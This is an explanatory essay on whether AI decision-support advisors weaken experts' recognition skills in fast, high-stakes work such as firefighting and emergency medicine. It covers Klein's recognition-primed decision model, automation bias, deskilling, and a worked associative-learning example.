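# Whether AI advisors erode expert pattern recognition in fast, high-stakes decisions

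## How experts recognise situations, and what an AI advisor might change

Expert pattern recognition is an experienced person's ability to see what kind of situation they are facing and roughly what to do. Firefighters, emergency doctors, pilots and military commanders rely on it when they have no time to list and compare their options. Many of them now work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that offers advice at the moment of decision, such as a mark on a live video, a likely diagnosis or a recommended treatment. The advice may be good, but experts may also come to rely on it instead of their own reading of the situation. A skill can fade when people stop using it, and those who start out with the software may never develop it. How far this happens is an open question, and answering it requires some understanding of how recognition works.

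### A fire in a laundry chute

The best-known account of it comes from fire commanders, whom the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed in the mid-1980s about difficult incidents. One captain described being called to a reported basement fire in an apartment complex on a snowy evening in December 1981. He arrived about five minutes later and saw a four-storey brick building with no smoke or flame showing. He went down to the basement by a side stairwell and found the fire in the laundry chute, a thin metal duct with a wooden casing that ran to the top floor.

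The commander assumed that the caller had rung soon after the fire started. Because his crew had come quickly, he thought the fire could not have climbed far and planned to attack it from above, on the second floor. About three minutes after he arrived, the hose crews reported that it had already passed the first and second floors and that the third was burning too. He walked round to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He called for more crews and switched to searching for residents and getting them out by the front stairs. About twenty people left the building.

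The captain in this account never compares two plans. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, built a model around this way of working. In a recognition-primed decision, an experienced person recognises the situation as a familiar type, thinks of a workable action first, and checks it by imagining how it would go. The type is usually a blend of many past cases rather than the memory of one fire.

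### The steps of a recognition-primed decision

Expert decisions start with situation assessment, which means working out what kind of situation this is, before or while choosing what to do. In a chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), *Decision Making in Action*, Klein returns to the laundry-chute fire and lists four things that come with recognising a type of situation: realistic goals, important cues, expected events, and a typical action. The captain assessed the situation twice that evening, and all four changed between the first assessment and the second.

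| | A young fire in a vertical shaft | A fire spreading through the building |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put it out before it gets away | Get the residents out |
| Cues to watch | How far up the chute the fire has climbed | The front stairs, now the main escape route |
| Expected events | Crews can get above the fire in time | The fire may outrun the evacuation |
| Typical action | Hoses to the lower floors | Stop fighting the fire, search, call for help |

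A cue is a perceptible feature of a situation that carries information about what is happening or will happen. Which features count as cues depends on the type of situation. The front stairs meant little to the captain for the first few minutes and a great deal afterwards, although the stairs themselves had not changed.

Cues can also be very hard to put into words. At a fire in a plastics factory, another commander's crew told him that part of the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, so he climbed up to feel it himself, then ordered everyone off. Klein and his colleagues couldn't find a way to describe that feel. People learn it by walking on sound roofs and weakened ones.

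When experts recognise a situation, one action comes to mind first. If there is time, they test it by mental simulation, imagining how it would unfold in that particular place with those particular people. For example, the leader of a rescue squad had to get an unconscious driver out of a wrecked car. Other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters to force the doors, but he had noticed that the crash had almost severed the roof. He spent a few seconds picturing how his crew could lift the man out through the top, at what angle and with what support for his back, then pictured it again and gave the order. It worked, though he had not foreseen that the driver's legs would be stuck under the dashboard.

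Sometimes the imagined action fails. A lieutenant had to secure a semi-conscious woman who lay face down across the metal supports of a highway sign. The standard harness fastens from the front. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger all of them. The next standard device, a strap, had the same fault, and he couldn't think of another way to rig it that his crew could follow. He then thought of a ladder belt, which goes on easily from behind. This took him less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better.

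The method stops at the first action that looks good enough. This saves time when a fire is growing, but it can miss a better action that the decision-maker would have considered next. Klein acknowledges in his 1993 chapter that people without enough experience may consider a bad action first or fail to imagine what is wrong with it. He adds that in some tasks even experts should not stop at the first plausible answer. For example, a commander guessing the enemy's next move needs to identify the worst thing the enemy might do, and relying on recognition can produce tunnel vision.

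### When expectations fail

The expected events also let the expert keep checking whether they have understood the situation. When water reaches the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At the plastics factory it did not, and the commander concluded that the fire was burning somewhere further in. In the model, when an expectation fails, the expert goes back to the start to look for more information and reassess. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* draws this as a pattern-matching loop, which the expert has to complete before entering a second loop to simulate the action.

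The 1988 report describes a captain fighting a house fire from the ground floor. He sprayed the flames, but they kept coming back. The room was too hot for the fire he could see, and too quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered his men out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues explain instead that heat, noise and the effect of water fitted together in his experience, and here they did not. He recognised that this was not the fire he had taken it for, though he didn't realise it was in the basement. He could do that only because he had his own expectations of how the fire should behave.

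### Where an AI advisor comes in

An AI advisor is a system that gives a person a flag, diagnosis, forecast or recommended action and leaves the decision to that person. Each kind of advice enters the recognition process at a different point. A flag points to a cue, as when computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas in an image or live video for a clinician to inspect. A diagnosis names the type of situation, a forecast supplies an expectation, and a recommended action supplies the final step, what to do, without the earlier ones.

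*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) is about whether an AI system should give emergency clinicians a recommendation or only information about the patient when they make time-critical decisions. In 1988, Klein and his colleagues predicted that under time pressure people would ignore aids that offered options, or would do worse with them, and that aids to understanding the situation would help. They had not tested this hypothesis, but it follows naturally from their model, because a bare recommendation gives people an action without the expectations that would help them notice if it was going wrong.

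The danger researchers discuss most is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which the automated cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, the failure happens while people are looking for information, before they choose what to do. Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which someone misses something because the system did not flag it.

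Suppose the captain at the laundry-chute fire had carried a tablet that agreed with his first assessment and recommended attacking from the second floor. If he had then kept his hoses there because the screen had not changed, even as his crews reported fire above them, he would have made a commission error. Skipping the walk round to the front because he had received no alert about the fourth floor would have been an omission error.

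Automation bias occurs while a person has the advice in front of them. Deskilling and never-skilling develop over months and years, and both refer to unaided performance, meaning how well someone does the task with the system switched off. Deskilling is a fall in the unaided performance of someone who once had the skill. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the relevant work during training. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds "mis-skilling", where a clinician absorbs the system's errors into their own later reasoning. The vocabulary is not settled, and Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use "upskilling inhibition" for something close to never-skilling.

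### Four questions that need different evidence

Asking whether AI advisors erode expert recognition runs together four questions, and a study that settles one of them can leave the others untouched.

Good results while the system is running cannot show whether its advice is displacing the expert's own assessment, because someone who copies correct advice gives the same answer as someone who thinks the case through and agrees. Their answers differ when the advice is wrong, so the informative experiments include wrong advice. They are better still if they record what each person thought before seeing the advice.

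Whether experts do worse once the system is gone is a separate question. Khozam (2026), chief pharmacy information officer at two British health trusts, complains in *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling* that everyone asks whether staff are ready for AI, when they should also ask whether staff are ready to work safely without it. Answering that requires measuring unaided performance before and after a period of use, as researchers have done with doctors who perform colonoscopies. A comparison group that never had the system helps a lot, because caseloads, staff and equipment also change over a few months.

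A before-and-after comparison doesn't work for newcomers, because they have no earlier skill to lose. To find out whether they fail to learn the cues, researchers have to train similar groups with and without the advisor, then test both groups without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* illustrates the concern with a trainee planning treatment for a complex fracture. If the software classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the trainee may get very good at verifying an answer without learning how to produce one. An experienced surgeon can compare the recommendation with years of cases, but the trainee doesn't have that experience to draw on.

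Advice may also help, either with the decision at hand or with learning, and these benefits can coexist with the harms. An advisor that is right more often than the captain would improve his results even if he followed it blindly, though he would still be helpless when it was wrong. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, holds that intuition deserves trust only when it rests on repeated experience with reliable feedback. Many working environments provide little feedback. A system might help people learn by supplying some, when it points out a cue they missed and turns out to be right.

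### What counts as fast

A crew may have a few seconds to respond to a cockpit alarm, while a trauma team has minutes for many of its decisions. Live endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut through a camera on a flexible tube, also takes minutes, though any single growth may be in view only briefly. Greengrass points out that in a time-critical procedure a clinician may have little chance to question a system's reasoning before acting, while a risk estimate in an outpatient clinic allows a proper review. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, stress reduces people's attention to context and makes their thinking less flexible. The paper treats this as a reason to provide decision support, but it could equally be a reason to expect that people under stress will not check that support.

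Klein and his colleagues also noted in 1988 that a commander may decide quickly just because the answer is obvious, not because of an emergency. Their timings covered only the choice of an action, not the time the commander spent working out the situation, which the researchers came to see as often the most important part. An advisor that gives advice during that earlier period could matter a great deal, even if the choice itself is almost instant.

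Much of the evidence on AI advice comes from slower or less dangerous work than this, such as reading still images, judging written cases, or solving simplified problems on a screen. Researchers use such tasks because they know the right answers and can plant wrong advice without hurting anyone. But a still image does not change while someone looks at it, so it can't break an expectation as the hot, quiet room did. Colonoscopy is closer because it is live and consequential, but the software looks for one kind of cue, and the doctor already knows what type of situation it is. A change in how well doctors spot growths is therefore direct evidence about noticing cues, but much weaker evidence about the kind of judgement behind the switch from fighting the fire to searching for residents.

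## Field studies of experts deciding under time pressure

Most of what researchers know about recognition-primed decisions comes from asking experts how they made them. In 1985 Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers from American fire departments. The officers, most of them chiefs, had 12 to 37 years of experience, with an average of 23. The US Army paid for the study, hoping this kind of knowledge could form the basis of future decision aids.

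### How the interviews worked

The officers described 32 incidents that had been hard to command, including two rescues and a gas leak. Nineteen had happened within the past year. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back over the events, put them on a timeline, and asked at each step what the officer had noticed, what else they could have done, and why they had acted as they did. The researchers had expected commanders to weigh two options, so they asked about deliberation first and looked for another explanation only when an officer could not describe any. This order makes it less likely that they led officers to the explanation they eventually reached.

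The researchers counted decision points, moments when more than one course of action was open. The commanders seldom thought of these as decisions. The researchers sometimes asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an option themselves, to establish that an alternative had existed. They then sorted the 156 decision points by how the commander had made the choice.

| How the commander decided | Oil pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
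|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new course of action | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Recognition accounted for 127 of the 156 decisions (81%) and comparison for just under 12%. Commanders made 122 of the decisions in less than a minute, although the researchers included vague answers such as "immediately" in that count. Only three of the recognition cases involved a particular remembered incident. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and had the crowd moved back.

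The pumping-station fire burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They discussed many decisions in groups, sometimes for several hours, and eventually brought in consultants. They compared options far more often than commanders did elsewhere. Working in groups may explain some of this, but the model also predicts more comparison when people run out of relevant experience.

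### What the percentages measure

The figure of 81% depends on how many small choices the researchers counted. Klein (1993), in *A Recognition-Primed Decision (RPD) Model of Rapid Decision Making*, compares it with several later studies. One of them, also of fire commanders, counted only unusual command decisions. Recognition accounted for just 58% of these decisions among experts and 46% among novices. Klein takes this as a sign that less experienced people rely more on analysis. The difference is in the direction he suggests, but the experts' figure comes from only 48 decision points, so a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

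The type of decision also mattered. Commanders of forest fires used recognition for 56% of their decisions about fighting the fire, but for only 39% of organisational decisions, such as whether to relieve someone of command. Design engineers, who were under no time pressure, used it for 60% of their difficult decisions. Army cadets in their first ten days of learning to lead a tank platoon used it for 42%.

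The cadets' result is a reason to doubt that these percentages measure skill. Although they had barely begun training, the cadets chose a course of action without comparing it with another in two cases out of five. When someone acts on their first idea, the decision counts as recognition whether or not the idea is good. So if commanders still decided quickly and without comparing options after a year of working with an AI advisor, that would not show that their skill was intact.

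### Checking the commanders' memories

People forget, tidy up their stories, and often cannot observe how they reached a judgement. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, concedes that interview data of this kind are mostly introspection and treats them as a source of ideas and hypotheses. Another weakness of the 1988 report is that the researchers did not formally test whether two people would code an incident the same way, because coding each one took three to seven hours. Instead, they read and criticised each other's work. In a later study, coders agreed in 87% to 94% of cases, but their agreement does not show that the commanders remembered correctly.

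Commanders might also compare options without being aware of it. Klein replies that nobody can prove a negative, and that those who believe in the hidden comparison must show that it happens. He adds that people are unlikely to carry out an analysis in under a minute and that every commander denied doing so. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't settle whether commanders compare options unconsciously. The answer may not matter much for AI advice, because a commander who does so still needs cues learned at earlier fires.

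Some studies observed expert commanders at work instead of relying only on their memories. The research for *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) included observation during a forest fire that involved 4,000 crew members. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) provided a better check by analysing commanders' helmet-camera footage from 33 incidents in Britain. Coders divided the footage into assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying one out. After assessing the situation, commanders were significantly more likely to go straight to action than to form a plan, even at the start of an incident.

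Two of the same researchers, Cohen-Hatton and Honey, point out in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* that this could mean either that the commanders didn't plan or that they planned without showing it. The footage therefore supports the interviews' finding that open deliberation is uncommon at a fire, but it can't show whether commanders deliberated silently.

### Whether the decisions were good

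The 1988 study was about how commanders decided, and the researchers did not assess whether the decisions were correct, though they did notice some mistakes. At a restaurant fire, a commander went down to a lower basement to look for the flames before ordering any hoses, because he thought he would be quicker without a crew. When he found the fire, he lost time running back up several flights of stairs to fetch the crew and lead them down.

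The researchers also had no independent test of who was an expert. They relied on rank and years of service, and some departments chose the officers for them. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, acknowledge that rank and experience are not always good guides to performance. They add that the best people may be too busy for a long interview or dislike talking about their work, and that experts may be unwilling to contradict one another in public. Colleagues' opinions are some help, since firefighters see whose fires spread, but a commander with a good reputation may have had easier fires.

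Chess provides a firmer standard for judging experts' first ideas. Klein's 1997 report describes an experiment in which 16 skilled players thought aloud while searching for a good move in four difficult positions. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to the 20 of 124 legal moves they considered playable. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) had earned points, compared with about 16% expected from picking moves at random.

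This is good evidence that experience can produce a sound first idea. But more than a third of the first ideas were not worth playing, even though the players were skilled and could see the whole board. The commander therefore still needs the next step, imagining how the action would go, to catch poor first ideas.

Kahneman and Klein's 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about specific babies and drew up a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

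Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and researchers turned the cues into a training programme for new staff. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often nurses suspected an infection that wasn't there, so the study doesn't establish how accurate they were overall. It does show that people can put an expert's unspoken cues into words and try to teach them. Software based only on the literature published at the time would have missed some of these cues.

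### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein its successes. They expected to disagree, but largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. For that intuition to be trustworthy, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what people can observe and what happens next. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

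There are probably cues that a building is about to collapse or that a baby is falling ill. Share prices are different, because any public information that could predict them is already in the price. A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands but learns which bets are favourable.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

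Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of conviction persisted. Confidence often comes from how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very consistent when it is redundant. An expert therefore can't rely on how confident they feel when deciding whether to overrule an AI advisor.

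Expertise also varies from task to task. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Klein stresses that real experts can often tell when a case is unfamiliar, while Kahneman worries more about professionals who remain confident in tasks where they have no skill. Both happen within a single job. An AI advisor could weaken a valuable skill in one part of a doctor's work and replace guesswork in another, and an average score would not show either effect.

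### When a formula does better

The field studies compare experts with less experienced colleagues, whereas sceptics compare experts with formulas, which are often more accurate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of outcomes such as academic success or violence with those of simple statistical models. The models used only some of the clinicians' information but were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found a less one-sided result. Formulas did better in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

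Part of the explanation is that a person may judge the same case differently at different times, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

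Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly outperform people in noisy tasks with weak cues, because formulas are consistent, and in highly predictable tasks, because people's attention occasionally lapses. People usually learn strong cues when feedback is good. In lending, which is a noisy task, formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgement, and decisions are now faster, cheaper and fairer. If loan officers have become worse at recognising a reliable borrower as a result, that matters little. Recognition is worth protecting where it is better than the software, or where people will need it when the software fails.

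Fires and emergency departments are harder to place on either side of that line. Many of the tasks on which formulas won by most, such as predicting job turnover or the length of a psychiatric stay, do not need an answer within a minute. A formula also needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change, and a burning building offers few of these. But the formulas in these studies used information that somebody had already recorded. Software that finds patterns in live video competes better with experts. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein could say that no study had found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that a formula had used, but that is much less safe to assume now.

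Both men want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, in case it performs badly or conditions change. But they also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, and they acknowledge that adequate supervision can be difficult to maintain.

### What an advisor would have to disturb

None of these field studies included an AI advisor, but they indicate that to erode experts' pattern recognition, an advisor would have to reduce their direct contact with the cues, make their feedback less reliable, or stop them from forming their own expectations.

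In the 1988 study, a commander faced a chemical plant fire that could have made nearby storage tanks explode. Foam would put out the fire and water would cool the tanks, but using both at once would dilute the foam. He started with water, watched the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks until he judged them cool enough, and then switched to foam. Software with a temperature sensor could have signaled when to switch, perhaps more safely. But he would then have had no reason to watch the steam, and a trainee beside him would have learned to watch the screen. The temperature reading could also help the trainee learn to recognize when tanks are cooling, if it prompted them to look at the tanks as the temperature fell.

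Feedback is easier to spoil without anyone noticing. A commander who thinks a roof is sound but orders the crew off because the software recommends it may never find out whether the roof was sound. Hospital staff could also repeat the typhoid doctor's mistake in a new form. If they treat every patient the software flags and most recover, they may take the recoveries as proof that the flags were correct.

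The habit of forming expectations seems fairly easy to change, at least for the better. Cohen-Hatton and Honey gave some British commanders about an hour of training in three questions to ask themselves before acting: why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. Other commanders received standard training. Both groups then dealt with a house fire, a road collision and a burning skip in virtual reality. Two further experiments tested commanders on the same incidents staged on a training ground and on a real house fire. In all three experiments, those who had learned the questions were more likely to make explicit plans and to anticipate how the situation would develop. The virtual-reality test began within an hour of the training, so it can't show whether the habit lasts.

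An advisor that supplied the action could instead encourage people to go straight from assessment to action. But the commanders in the helmet footage often did this without any software, so it would be premature to blame the advisor for it.

A loss of this kind could also stay hidden for a long time. In most of the 1988 incidents, commanders changed their view of the situation three to five times as new information came in. But the researchers attributed only three of the 156 decisions to a mismatch between what a commander saw and the familiar pattern, as when the captain ordered his men out of the hot, quiet house. The officers had chosen these incidents because they were difficult or unusual, so such mismatches are probably even rarer in routine work. A commander who had become worse at noticing them might go months without a fire that revealed the decline.

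## Theories of how advice could weaken or strengthen recognition

Long before AI advisors existed, engineers worried about skills that fade unnoticed between emergencies. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator does the rest, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, which requires skills the operator no longer uses. Bainbridge cites studies of people changing a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be inexperienced again. They will also have to take over when something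 unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

Knowledge also becomes easier to retrieve the more often people use it, and they come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Spending on human training might therefore need to be highest for the most successful systems, where people rarely have to intervene.

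Monitoring is also a weak safeguard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argued from earlier research on skill, memory and attention, and did not measure whether operators got worse. The paper is also mostly about machines that act by themselves. A commander with an AI advisor still goes to every fire and gives the orders, so what he stops practising is less obvious. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) offer a plausible answer in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*: people can keep doing a task while no longer doing the thinking it involves. If software helps a surgeon choose the technique and find the anatomy, the surgeon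 keeps operating and the operations keep going well, so the surgeon would have less reason to suspect a decline in skill than someone returning from a year's leave.

There are several ways this could happen. They call for different remedies, and each makes a prediction that an experiment could refute.

### While the advice is on the screen

The simplest theory is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards the first one they see. The effect could be strong in a recognition-primed decision, because the type of situation experts think they are in determines which features they treat as cues. A doctor who reads "probable pneumonia" before meeting the patient may look mainly for signs of pneumonia. If anchoring is the problem, wrong advice should do less damage when people commit to an assessment before seeing the advice.

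People can also give advice too little weight. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists did this with AI predictions and gained nothing from them on average. A fair test has to compare how far people move towards advice when it is right and when it is wrong, because moving towards advice isn't a mistake in itself.

Advice might also narrow the search for cues. If so, people with an advisor should spend less time looking at the raw information and miss things there that the system did not flag. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored gauges for failures in the aircraft's systems. The pilots spent 13.0% of their looking time on the gauges without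 alerts and 5.7% with alerts that never failed.

That was a sensible response to perfect alerts. Pilots whose alerts sometimes missed a failure spent 18.6% of their time on the gauges, more than pilots with no alerts. But the researchers had told these pilots what kind of mistake to expect, and a doctor or commander with new software may have no such warning. The experiment suggests that the more people trust a system, the more they narrow their search, which is dangerous mainly when they trust it too much.

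A recommended action could also lead experts to skip mental simulation, the step in which they imagine how the action would go. If so, people who receive only a recommendation should be worse than people who work out the action themselves at saying what they expect to happen next, and slower to notice when it doesn't happen. If their expectations are just as good, they haven't skipped the step.

Bainbridge gives a reason to think that following advice could weaken recognition. Manual operators keep predictions and decisions about the process in their heads, rather than raw readings. These take time to build up, and some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only followed instructions has less of this knowledge to draw on. Bainbridge adds that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they generate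 the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent".

Help with one part of a job can free people to think about another. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency. An AI advisor that handled the paperwork at a fire might likewise give the commander more time to imagine how the fire will develop.

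Automation researchers call a broader version of this trade-off the lumberjack effect. The more of a task the system does, the better the results when it works and the worse the results when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether the effect applies in complex real-world settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence did not properly test it.

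### After months of use

Anchoring and narrow search should stop when someone switches the system off, but Macnamara and colleagues point out that lost skill is harder to recover. A doctor who lets the software read one routine scan loses almost no skill, but *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the accumulated result of many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable and efficient.

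Research on disuse finds that mainly cognitive skills decay more than mainly physical ones. Macnamara and colleagues therefore expected AI advisors to weaken skills more than autopilots do, since the advisors take over more of the thinking. They were extrapolating, because in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

If disuse erodes recognition, experts should get worse at whatever the advisor does for them and stay good at the rest, and regularly handling cases without it should protect them. If doctors who switched the system off every other day declined as much as those who never did, disuse would be the wrong explanation. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss from disuse, in which the loss and AI adoption reinforce each other. This can produce two stable states, so where people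 end up depends on where they start. If they keep enough practice while using AI, only one stable state remains.

Performance can fall even when people keep their skills. Germenis (2026) argues in *Ontological deskilling* that precision medicine is regrouping patients by molecular type and risk, so a doctor who recognises the older disease categories as well as ever may still be unprepared. To distinguish this from skill lost through disuse, researchers could test doctors on the kinds of cases they originally learned.

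Advice might also affect recognition through motivation. Bainbridge describes monitoring as boring but very responsible work that gives operators no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities it demands. Operators don't always accept this, and at one automated plant the night shift ran the process by hand whenever no manager was there. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, suggest that doctors who rely too much on AI may lose confidence in their own decisions and then rely on it even more. They acknowledge that systematic evidence about the mechanisms is limited.

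People who have only lost motivation should improve as soon as they have a reason to try, for example if their employer pays them for unaided accuracy. People who have lost the skill through disuse will also need practice.

### How advice could help

Advice can draw attention to a cue that someone has missed. When the drone pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with perfect alerts responded to a system failure in 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 11.5 seconds for those without alerts. But alerts would strengthen recognition only if people noticed more failures after the alerts were removed. The pilots with perfect alerts looked at the gauges less than half as much as the others, which is some reason to doubt that this would happen.

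Advice could also strengthen recognition by giving people faster feedback. Kahneman and Klein argue that people need prompt feedback on valid cues to develop trustworthy intuition. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, whereas software can respond in seconds. If this faster response helps people learn, those who make a judgement before seeing accurate advice should get better at judging without it.

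*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants made a choice about nutrition and then saw a simulated AI recommendation with an explanation. Their decisions improved, but they learned nothing. Participants in another condition, who had to engage with the explanation to reach a decision, did learn. So people don't automatically learn from an advisor's feedback, even when they answer first, which is the obvious remedy for anchoring.

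The content of the feedback may matter more. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who received explanations addressing the mistake they were likely to make averaged 0.47 on a measure of learning, compared with 0.32 for people who had no AI. Explanations may also suit beginners better than experts. Greengrass discusses the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps people without a mental framework becomes redundant or even disruptive once they have one. But an experienced doctor can still be a beginner with an unfamiliar illness.

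### A worked example of learning a cue

Learning theory gives a more precise reason to expect that advice will affect trainees and experts differently. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of how animals learn that one event signals another. As Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, explain, it captures the idea that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them. Each cue has a weight, which changes after every case:

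change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the weights of all cues present)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a finding.

Suppose a trainee sees 20 cases in which the same cue always comes before the same outcome. The outcome counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the cue's weight starts at 0. In the first case the error is 1, so the weight rises to 0.1. In the second the error is 0.9, so the weight rises to 0.19. After 20 cases the weight is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

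Now suppose the trainee also sees advice that is always correct and as noticeable as the cue. In the first case, the cue and the advice each gain 0.1 in weight. Together they now predict 0.2 of the outcome, which leaves an error of 0.8 in the second case, so each weight rises by 0.08 to 0.18. After 20 cases the trainee's predictions are almost perfect, but the cue's weight has leveled off near 0.49. If the advice is then switched off, the trainee can predict only about half of the outcome from the cue.

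| | Cue's weight at the start | Cue's weight after 20 cases | Advice's weight after 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee without advice | 0 | 0.88 | none |
| Trainee with equally noticeable advice | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trainee with advice that has three times the learning rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Expert who already knows the cue, with advice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The expert already predicts the outcome, so there is no error left and neither weight changes. Psychologists call this blocking, and they call the trainee's problem overshadowing. If the cue is always valid, the rule therefore predicts that advice will harm learners but do little harm to experts. Any loss among experts would need another cause, such as disuse, since the rule does not include forgetting. The rule also predicts that trainees can catch up. A trainee who stopped at 0.49 would reach 0.88 after about 14 more cases with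 feedback but no advice.

Experts are more likely to lose what they have learned about a cue when it is only partly reliable, as many cues at a fire or a bedside are. For example, an expert might have learned to give a weight of 0.80 to a cue that the outcome follows 80% of the time. An infallible advisor then starts flagging exactly the cases in which the outcome will follow. Each time the cue appears without a flag, nothing happens and the cue loses weight. On average, its weight falls to about 0.70 after 20 cases and 0.33 after 100, and eventually approaches 0. With an advisor that was right nine times out of ten, it would settle near 0.31. Under this rule, a more accurate advisor reduces the weight of the expert's cue more.

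It is hard to say how far real experts behave like this. In an experiment that Siegel and Allan describe, Gluck and Bower asked people to diagnose imaginary patients. One symptom was equally good evidence for a common disease and a rare one, yet people diagnosed the rare disease more often, and a network that learned by an equivalent rule made the same mistake. But the rule leaves out timing and has other known failures. According to *The fate of redundant cues*, it is still uncertain exactly why people and animals learn little from redundant cues. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023) report in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* that overshadowing in people weakens when a cue's category is relevant. Instructors might therefore prevent some of the harm by telling trainees that the colour of smoke matters.

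Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), in *Selectivity in associative learning*, also raise the possibility that people may learn a cue but not show it. An expert who had only stopped using a cue should recover as soon as the advice disappears, without retraining.

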